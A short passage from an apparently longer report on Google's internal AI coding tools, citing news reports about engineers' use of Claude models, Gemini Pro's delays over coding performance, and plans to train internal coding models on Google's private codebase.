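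Reports suggest that, for at least some Google engineers, a model's general ability can outweigh its familiarity with the codebase. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that some engineers preferred Anthropic's Claude Code, although Google barred most employees from using it (Slashdot, *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*). Bloomberg later reported that Google's next Gemini Pro was months late because the model's coding fell short of internal goals (The Next Web, *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*). Any specialised version of that model would have inherited the same weakness.

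By September, Google had given more of its engineers access to Claude Opus 5. *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they use it through Google's development platform, Antigravity, under quotas. Google confirmed that engineers can use selected outside models for specialised work. Most of that work may involve code outside google3, and Gemini for Google has no special advantage on such code.

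Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), however, relays a report by The Information that Google was planning to train new coding models on its private codebase for its own staff. Google reportedly cannot release such models to the public, so it would have to maintain them alongside the ones it sells.
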